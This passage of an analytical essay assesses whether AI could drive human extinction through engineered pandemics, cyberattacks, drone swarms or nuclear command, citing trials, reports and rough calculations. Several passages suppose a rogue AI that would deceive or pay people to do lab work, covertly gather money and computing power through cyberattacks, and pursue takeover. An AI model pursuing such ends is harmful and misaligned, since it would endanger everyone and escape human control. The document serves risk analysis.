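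None of this shows that a novice could do the physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The virus was benign, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

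Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

The AI group did slightly better in other ways. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible range from 0.74 (AI hurts) to 2.62 (AI helps a lot). They had designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have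 missed a modest one.

The trial also made some stages easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into tasks that nobody had to join together. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with chatbots, and a better model.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a reanalysis of the trial called *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' chat logs and notebooks to see where the AI group had gone wrong. They focused on choosing the right components from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them, a step that takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded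 at the bench, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main problem.

But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong components, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The lab work was therefore perhaps half as hard as it had seemed, and bad advice from the models explained much of the rest of the apparent difficulty.

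Better advice might have made a considerable difference. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had used the right components and method, and 41% had succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been more careful there. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

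Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is a reasonable inference from the quality of the advice, but only another trial can measure what people do with it. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

Experts are a different case because they can recognize some bad advice. In tests Anthropic had run by spring 2026, its models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than they could with the internet alone. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

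The Active Site result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists beforehand. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

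The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial where AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their estimate rose only to 0.7%, so they evidently thought an attacker would still face other problems. An outbreak counted as major if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so these estimates are almost no help in judging the risk of extinction.

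### Is lack of hands-on skill a real barrier?

Many people who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much easier argue that a chatbot can't pass on tacit knowledge. This is know-how that is hard to write down, such as how a procedure should feel, or what a failing experiment looks like before the instruments show it.

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that tacit knowledge is a poor safeguard to rely on, and that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to spot common failures takes weeks to months, adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest forms of biological misuse need only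 the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer living systems.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for a bomb, which shows that a determined individual can master difficult practical work. But errors may matter less in chemistry than in biology. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, notes that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, whereas in biology the contaminant can multiply until it ruins the work.

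Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult released what its members believed was a deadly agent over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Nobody was harmed, because the cult had made mistakes at several stages. A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera exaggerates how delicate the work is, and that the cult was unusually incompetent, so others might not repeat its failure.

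Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, makes the strongest case on the other side. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that much of the necessary knowledge is held by teams and organizations, and that no single person has all of it. One Soviet factory received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but it took five years to produce the weapon and succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside its staff. She adds that turning a dangerous microbe into a weapon takes several further stages of development, each needing different skills, and that both the Soviet and the American programmes sometimes failed at them.

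She also argues that novices can't tell good AI advice from bad. The Active Site trial supports this, but the problem shrinks as models make fewer mistakes. Her argument about teams doesn't depend on how often models are wrong, and the trial couldn't test it because participants worked alone and for only eight weeks.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Jia and her co-authors consider the easiest way to do serious harm, while Ouagrham-Gormley describes a complete weapons programme. The harder task is the relevant one for extinction. No known disease has come close to killing everyone, so an attacker would need something worse than anything in nature, with no documented procedure to follow. That requires judgement of a kind that takes years to acquire, according to SecureBio's own scale. Before releasing a new disease, an attacker also could not know how it would behave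 in human populations. If SecureBio is right, we should worry more about deadly outbreaks, but that would not mean a novice could cause extinction.

AI could eventually supply some of that judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, describes an experiment in which a biological AI model designed a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. AI agents can now also operate some laboratory equipment. But AI-generated designs often fail and need physical testing, and Olvera notes that today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and that experts must recalibrate them for each new one.

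### Materials, laboratories and who already has them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who think that novices would still have serious trouble getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. It finds mixed evidence on how much AI helps. Earlier studies mostly found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that AI helped substantially with tasks meant to represent parts of weapons development. Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, which takes less evidence than showing that they would.

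Better evidence is hard to get. Researchers who tested the real task could break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons, so they test harmless substitutes instead. Governments classify much of what they know, particularly about other states. The report also does not settle whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient.

Experts at established institutions already have laboratories and materials, and some of them use AI for worrying work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that might also serve a weapons programme. Two involved making viruses more dangerous, one concerned how viruses disable immune defences, and two concerned toxins. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company withheld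 their names and did not say that any of them intended harm.

They got very different amounts of help. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's filters blocked the initial requests, though Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research. In the other, the researcher used only weak models, which gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. For the work on immune defences, a much stronger model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The toxin research went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was expert work on new compounds with possible medical uses.

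Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases showed state-linked researchers going to some trouble to use American models for research with dangerous applications, but were not evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), was more cautious, saying that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, and that scientists might get around access limits simply because they want the best tools. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University credited Anthropic with catching the attempts, but objected that no American policy requires such checks.

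Two of the five cases involved toxins, which do not pass from person to person, so they could not have led to a pandemic. The other three are evidence that AI can speed up parts of an expert's work, but none of them shows anyone trying to kill all humans.

### From a terrible pandemic to extinction

Very few people want everyone dead. Terrorists generally have a cause or a community that they hope will outlast them, and a government has a population to protect. A government that planned a biological attack and tried to shield its own people would be trying to leave survivors. A pathogen could also be released by accident, but then nobody would be trying to find and kill the survivors.

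A disease that killed everyone who caught it would still have to reach everyone to cause extinction. People spread disease by travelling, trading, working and living close together, and they stop it by keeping apart. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, a ship brought the disease to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died, while neighbouring American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no deaths.

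A simple model shows how much depends on contact. Suppose that each infected person would infect five others in a population with no immunity. If people cut their contacts by 85%, each case leads to only 0.75 new ones on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If nobody changes their behaviour on purpose, but people meet fewer others as the population thins out, the share *s* who are never infected satisfies:

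s = e^(−5(1 − s))

The solution is about 0.007, which means that about 57 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would escape infection, even if every infected person died. The disease would run out of new people to infect before it reached them. But if the survivors kept meeting as many people as before, perhaps by gathering in the remaining towns for food and safety, then in the same model the disease would eventually infect everyone.

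Populations do not mix evenly, which makes it more likely that some people would survive a pandemic. Islands, remote settlements and people who already live apart have less contact with outsiders, and they can cut it off once they hear of the danger. RAND saw this isolation as the main obstacle to extinction by pathogen. For it to fail everywhere, the disease would have to reach every isolated community, either before the community knew to close itself off, after it reopened too soon, or because someone brought the disease in deliberately.

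Communities that depend on imported food, fuel or medicine are the most likely to reopen. Those that can feed themselves are better able to stay closed, and outsiders visit them least. They won't have to stay closed forever if the disease dies out elsewhere.

Society therefore both spreads the disease and defends against it. Airports and cities spread infection quickly, while laboratories identify it, health agencies warn people, and factories make protective equipment and vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several defences that would work whether or not an attacker had used AI, including disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs effective against many viruses. AI might also speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development.

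If society broke down, it would do less both to contain the disease and to spread it. Hospitals would close and official quarantines might collapse, but flights and shipping would also stop. Refugees could carry the disease for a while, but eventually the survivors would be too few and too far apart for it to reach them.

### A lone attacker, a state and an AI

A lone attacker is the one for whom uplift could matter most, since skill and intent rarely occur in the same person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could, and that one in 100,000 has the necessary skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is:

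8,200,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.008

If AI gave the skill to one person in a thousand, the expected number would be about 0.8. This is the best argument for taking help to novices seriously even when extremely few people would misuse it. But the 0.8 figure assumes that AI can supply everything an extinction attempt requires, which is far beyond what anyone has measured. The attacker would also still need materials, and would probably be dead, or stranded like everyone else, by the time only the isolated communities remained.

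A state programme has the laboratories, money and trained teams that a lone attacker lacks. AI could speed up its work, but would add less to its abilities than to a lone attacker's. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secrecy hinders such work, because covert programmes usually start with little relevant expertise and organize themselves in ways that make learning harder. A state could also keep some ships and aircraft running longer than anyone else, but it has no reason to use them to kill the rest of humanity, including its own people.

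These differences affect how to stop each of them. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to ScholarPeer's summary, *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) reports that RAND also counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack that health services can contain achieves less. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter someone who wanted to die along with everyone else. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead author, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

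An AI acting for itself would differ from both because the disease could not infect it. It could go on planning after its human helpers had died, and it would have no population of its own to protect. But at first it could not do the laboratory work itself. It would have to get people to do it through persuasion, payment or deception, or control automated laboratories that people had built and stocked. Later it would face the difficulty that RAND raised, of reaching the last survivors while the people maintaining it were dying. With enough robots it could overcome this, but it would then have other ways to kill people, and the pandemic would be only the first stage of a takeover.

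## Could AI-driven cyberattacks lead to extinction?

A cyberattack can kill people only indirectly, by interfering with computers that control things people need, such as electricity, clean water, food deliveries, hospital equipment or payments, or things that can kill them, such as weapons. The number of people it could kill therefore depends on what people have connected to computers and how well they cope when those computers fail.

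Cyberattacks have caused few known deaths. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. In October 2026 attackers changed the settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Week of outages, plus real attacks on refrigeration controllers* (2026). The attack also affected three blood banks, but they had an offline fallback.

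### From a power failure to deaths

Electricity matters most because almost everything else people depend on needs it. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a large blackout spreads to other systems. Phones, the internet, water supplies and fuel production fail, some within a day and others over days or months. Suppliers then struggle to deliver the parts that engineers need to repair the grid, which prolongs the blackout. People in cities run out of food and water and start to leave, and the disorder makes repairs even harder.

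| Time without power | What kills people | What can prevent the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Failure of medical equipment; accidents | Backup generators; switching the power back on by hand |
| Days | Heat, cold and unsafe water | Shelters, water tankers and generators for pumps |
| Weeks | Untreated illness; food shortages | Repairs, rationing and deliveries from outside |
| Months or longer | Hunger and infectious disease | Replacement equipment, evacuation and imported food |

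Manual operation can end a blackout before many people are in danger. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours by working the switches at the substations by hand, which was possible because the attack had left the power lines and transformers intact. Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Denkenberger and colleagues note that many large transformers are custom-built and that replacing one can take months or years.

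After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, a power outage of many months did not cause a famine, because ships and aircraft kept bringing food, fuel and repair crews. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) reports that less than 20% of the island's electricity was back after a month. Restoring power to nearly everyone took about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the disaster caused 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about one for every 1,100 residents, though the storm itself caused some of them.

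A larger region would be harder to supply from outside. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* models the food supply and checks the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the American grid and recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if they shared food fairly. The paper also considers a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that disables electrical equipment across most of the continental United States. In that scenario, the model predicts a possible famine after a year-long recovery, so the length of the outage matters more than how dramatic the initial failure is.

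Important systems also fail without an attacker. In November 2026, a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to American flights and problems at several banks led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. Skinner (2026) reports in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that officials found no evidence of one and blamed the flight stoppage on a problem during an upgrade of ageing equipment. The outages are evidence that modern infrastructure is fragile, but also that engineers usually fix it quickly.

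### If the power failed everywhere

A worldwide blackout would be far more dangerous because nobody could send help from outside. An attacker might cause one through either of two kinds of failure that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish: failures could spread from one service to another, or several services could fail together because they share a weakness. Shared software can fail worldwide, as it did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours. But technicians repaired most of them within days, and electricity grids vary in their equipment, software and operators. To cause a lasting worldwide blackout, an attacker would have to disable a great many grids at about the same time and keep people from restoring them.

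In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) list coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes of such a failure, though they note that attacks on infrastructure have so far been limited in scope. They modelled how such a failure would affect harvests of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. In the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. These losses are probably underestimates, because the model leaves out the loss of improved crop varieties.

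Harvests of half the normal size would not necessarily leave half the world without food, since farmers currently grow a great deal of grain for animals and biofuel. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare. The world has roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so each person's share would be:

1.3 × 1,500,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.24 tonnes a year

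That is about 650 grams of dry food a day, or roughly 2,500 calories, which would be just enough before subtracting seed, spoilage and animal feed. But *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* finds that measures such as wasting less food, feeding fewer crops to animals and planting more legumes could feed everyone, and that fishing from wind-powered ships, farming more land and extracting calories from crop residues could feed everyone several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) finds that nearly everyone's needs for water, shelter, health care and transport could also be met in the short and medium term.

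These studies show what is physically possible, but frightened people might achieve less. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the world has only a few months of stored food, that many people live far from where food grows, and that perhaps only a few thousand people know about the emergency measures. Without preparation, a years-long blackout could plausibly kill billions.

Denkenberger and colleagues consider it unlikely that losing industry would directly cause human extinction. They reach this view even though several of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the nonprofit behind much of this research, which promotes preparation for such catastrophes and so has some reason to stress the danger.

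The people best able to survive would be those who already live with little electricity or machinery. In 1800, before there were power grids, about a billion people were alive. Moersdorf and colleagues predict yield losses of up to 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, but much smaller losses in most African countries, where farmers use less fuel and fertilizer. About 700 million people have no electricity at home. If only 1% of them survived, that would still be seven million people, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thought could revive the species. Some people without electricity rely on imported food, medicine or tools, so they would suffer too, but a cyberattack could not directly affect a farmer who uses no computers.

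Some industrial sites could kill people nearby if they failed. Three reactors at Fukushima melted down after losing power in 2011, and the Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation. If hundreds of reactors failed and there were no crews to repair them, the toll could be much higher, but the deaths would be concentrated around the reactors and downwind of them. Chemical plants and dams are also dangerous mainly to people nearby.

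Human extinction could still come later if civilization never recovered. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest several obstacles to recovery: people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals, the climate may become less stable, and survivors may lose technical knowledge. A supervolcano or asteroid might then finish off a population that had no industry to protect it. This would probably take a very long time. From the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, in which nearly everyone lived without industry, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years without recovery would be:

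1 − (1 − 1/87,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about 11%

Their stricter limit, based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*, would give about 1.1%. A small population or a damaged environment would raise the risk, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### What AI had changed by late 2026

AI has become very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can use. By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 new ones that year, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

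Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this share has held steady. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. This comparison is uncertain because the total grew partly for administrative reasons. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones, since more organizations can now add flaws to the official catalogue.

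Google's narrower count avoids some of this problem. Its researchers found that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers acting faster on flaws that were already public, and think AI may be making this easier. In July, a VulnCheck researcher had said that AI was so far helping more with finding flaws than with exploiting them, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Google's figures suggest that this advantage for defenders may be shrinking.

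Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models so they can find flaws before attackers do. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 5,276 distinct, validated flaws. Of these, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the software's maintainers and marked only 217 as fixed.

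Much of the delay comes from human labour. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. But the ledger leaves out some of the project's benefits, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the models to fix their own software without the results appearing there, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*.

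AI also helps people carry out attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case from November 2025 in which an attacker used AI to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. When the report came out in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish. In long operations, AI systems tended to lose track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Models have improved since then, so these findings are weak evidence that future attacks will still need people.

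Defenders can use many of the same abilities. In a competition the report describes, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software. AI might also rewrite old programs to make them more secure. However, attackers can tolerate more mistakes than operators of critical services such as power stations, who need to know that a tool is reliable before they trust it and have no standard way to check.

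None of these figures measures the risk of mass death. A flaw in a photo-editing program counts the same as one in a power-station controller. To kill millions, a cyberattack would have to reach systems that keep people alive and do lasting damage in many places, despite repairs and manual operation. The figures mostly concern how an attack begins. AI can find a flaw in minutes, but that does not slow down a crew driving to a substation to close a switch. The danger would increase if operators gave up their manual controls, or if many of them relied on the same AI model and it failed everywhere at once.

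### A cyberattack alone and a cyberattack as one step

One weakness of a cyberattack as a complete pathway to extinction is that, unlike a pandemic, it disables what it needs to spread, which is working computers and networks. The last survivors would be people barely affected by computers, and the attacker would have no network through which to find or harm them.

An AI that carried out the attack would also cut off its own electricity, unless it had a separate supply and a way to maintain it. A person who used AI to cause the blackout would be even less able to pursue the survivors. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might use this dependence on electricity to stop a rogue AI by deliberately shutting down the world's supply, though this could cause mass starvation.

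Cyberattacks could matter much more as one step in another pathway to extinction. An attacker who breaks into computer systems can gain money, computing power or access to dangerous equipment that people would otherwise withhold. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, more than the estimated wealth of Aum Shinrikyo.

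| Pathway | What a cyberattack might supply | What the pathway would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Money; confusion among health agencies | Laboratory work, materials, spread and a way to reach isolated people |
| War | Access to weapons, or false information about an attack | A way to kill those who survive the war |
| Deliberate warming of the climate | Money; concealment | Enormous chemical production over a long period |
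| AI takeover | Money, computing power and control of machines | Power, repairs and a way to overcome continued resistance |

Suppose a pathway to extinction requires three things, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of obtaining each by consent or deception. The attacker then gets all three one time in 1,000. If cyberattacks raise each chance to 50%, the attacker gets all three one time in eight, which is 125 times as often. These figures are invented, but they show how an ability that could not cause extinction alone might greatly increase the danger from something else. But if the pathway also needs something that does not exist yet, such as robots that can run an economy without people, the chance of success stays at zero even if the attacker steals the other three things.

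An attacker may also lose what it steals. Owners can disconnect hijacked machines, banks can freeze accounts, and large AI models need powerful computers whose owners may notice someone else using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experimental malware has relied on outside AI services, which can suspend the attacker's account, and that current models are too large to embed in the malware itself. An attacker running a downloaded model on its own computers could not be cut off this way, but it would still need somewhere to keep the computers running.

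The two uses of cyberattacks call for almost opposite behaviour. Someone trying to kill people through a blackout wants as much disruption as possible, which alerts everyone to the attack. An AI gathering resources for a takeover would want to avoid detection, and would have good reason to protect the power grid for as long as it needed the grid.

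## Could autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command kill everyone?

Weapons can kill many people directly, whereas an engineered disease must first spread and a blackout must last. Armed forces already use AI in some of their weapons. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat from people's use of AI, partly because new technologies have so often done great damage in wars. Its scores are based on intuition and cover any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so they are of little use for judging the risk of extinction in particular. Most of the research concerns two kinds of weapon: drones that choose their own targets, and nuclear missiles.

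### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the United Nations definition given in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) notes that dozens of countries have for years used simple versions, such as automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching their ships. It also cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets with no human operator involved.

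Weapons that find and attack people on their own are newer, and their use is harder to confirm. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without an operator's control. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, so jamming the radio link doesn't stop them. A person usually still picks the target, which puts these drones just outside the UN definition of autonomous weapons. Letting the drones pick their own targets would mostly take better software and commanders willing to allow it.

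On 21 November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the technology. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

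The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support binding rules or are open to them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but these don't include the states with the largest arsenals.

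Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to prevent extinction. Maas and colleagues observe that the debate has mostly been about whether machine killing is lawful and whether it violates human dignity, and much less about how many people such weapons could kill. Requiring a human to approve each attack would slow down a mass killing, but limiting the number of weapons would address the danger more directly.

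### Could drone swarms kill on a global scale?

Maas and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to do so in the near future. A million deaths is about one person in 8,200, so a weapon could kill far more people than their definition requires and still not come close to causing extinction.

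Cost is not the main obstacle to mass killing with drones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre supposed that a small lethal drone might cost $100, that half of all attacks might succeed, and that delivery might double the total cost. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. By this calculation, drones are somewhat less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction, but governments control the materials for them less tightly.

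The paper puts more weight on production. A 2019 industry estimate projected that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Civilians bought about five million drones in 2020. If the factories making civilian drones all switched to weapons, attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe "could come into range", but nobody was close to doing that.

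This part of Maas and colleagues' case is now weaker. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small, cheap and flown by people. They did warn that a war between comparable powers might change the numbers quickly, and the war in Ukraine has done so.

Their other reasons have held up better. States that want to threaten a city already have nuclear weapons, so swarms would probably add to those arsenals without replacing them. Procurement rules, cautious commanders and embarrassing accidents also slow the adoption of new military technology. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack of that size unnoticed. The researcher Alexey Turchin, whose work the chapter discusses, thought swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged, armed forces adopted swarms as a strategic weapon, and more advanced AI arrived late.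 Even then, he doubted swarms could threaten human survival.

The chapter leaves some cases open. For example, drones could carry other weapons of mass destruction, and the death toll would then depend on the weapon. A government could also turn swarms on its own people, but the killing would be limited to that country.

### What a worldwide campaign would take

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what it would take to kill everyone with drones, but a rough one is easy to make. Aguirre's assumptions imply two drones for each person:

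8,200,000,000 × 2 = 16.4 billion drones

At $100 each, doubled to cover delivery, 16.4 billion lethal drones would cost about $3.3 trillion. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, so the money exists. At $400 each, which is closer to what small attack drones have cost in Ukraine, they would cost about $13 trillion including delivery. Production is a bigger problem. The civilian drone industry expected to sell 9.6 million drones a year by 2030, and making 16.4 billion at that rate would take 1,700 years. If factories made lethal drones as fast as they make smartphones, about 1.2 billion a year, it would still take over 13 years, and other governments would notice.

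Those figures assume that half of all attacks succeed, which might be true of a surprise attack on a crowd. It would not be true of people who knew what was happening and had gone into hiding, so the last survivors need a separate estimate. Suppose that a search drone flies for half an hour at 50 kilometres an hour, sees a strip 100 metres wide, and has to return to a base within 10 kilometres to recharge. After allowing for the trip out and back, it searches about one square kilometre per flight. There are roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, and each base covers 314 of them:

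135,000,000 ÷ 314 ≈ 430,000 bases

| Requirement for searching all land once a week | Rough amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, at ten per base | 4.3 million | About twice Ukraine's output in 2024 |
| Electricity, at 0.1 kilowatt-hours per flight | 0.7 terawatt-hours a year | Less than 0.01% of what the world generates |
| Replacement batteries, at 400 flights each | 18 million a year | Far fewer than the phone industry uses |
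| Bases | 430,000 | About three times the number of filling stations in the United States |

The drones, batteries and electricity required are surprisingly modest, but the bases would be hard to keep running. Each would need its own power once the grid had failed, along with regular deliveries, repairs and some protection from weather and attacks by survivors. Many would have to be in mountains, rainforest or tundra without roads. The estimate also understates the difficulty, because small drones can't see people under trees, inside buildings, in caves or far out at sea.

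Supply lines would therefore limit a campaign more than weapons would. An attacker could stockpile a few years' worth of batteries and spare drones, as armies do with ammunition, and run a short campaign after the factories closed. A longer campaign would need mines, refineries, battery plants and chip factories, as well as lorries and aircraft to carry their products. The people who run all of these today would be among the targets.

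### Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers and could kill far more than a million people in a day, so AI would not have to add any destructive power. It would only have to make someone more likely to use them. Maas and colleagues consider this a much greater danger than drone swarms, and describe six ways it could happen:

1. A state could let AI authorize launches or choose targets. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, which could launch its missiles semi-automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. It still had a few human operators.
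2. AI could speed up a conflict until leaders had too little time to think. It might not even have to work, because a government that believed its rival had such a system could rush a decision anyway.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces merely rely on, such as power grids, intelligence databases or the vehicles that move warheads.
4. False information generated by AI could mislead leaders about what was happening. A third party might spread it on purpose to start a war between two others.
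5. AI could help intruders get into the networks that control nuclear forces. Some of these networks also serve conventional forces, so a state might mistake an ordinary military intrusion for preparation for a nuclear strike.
6. AI could help one state track another's hidden weapons, such as missile submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to fire first, and so might the state doing the tracking.

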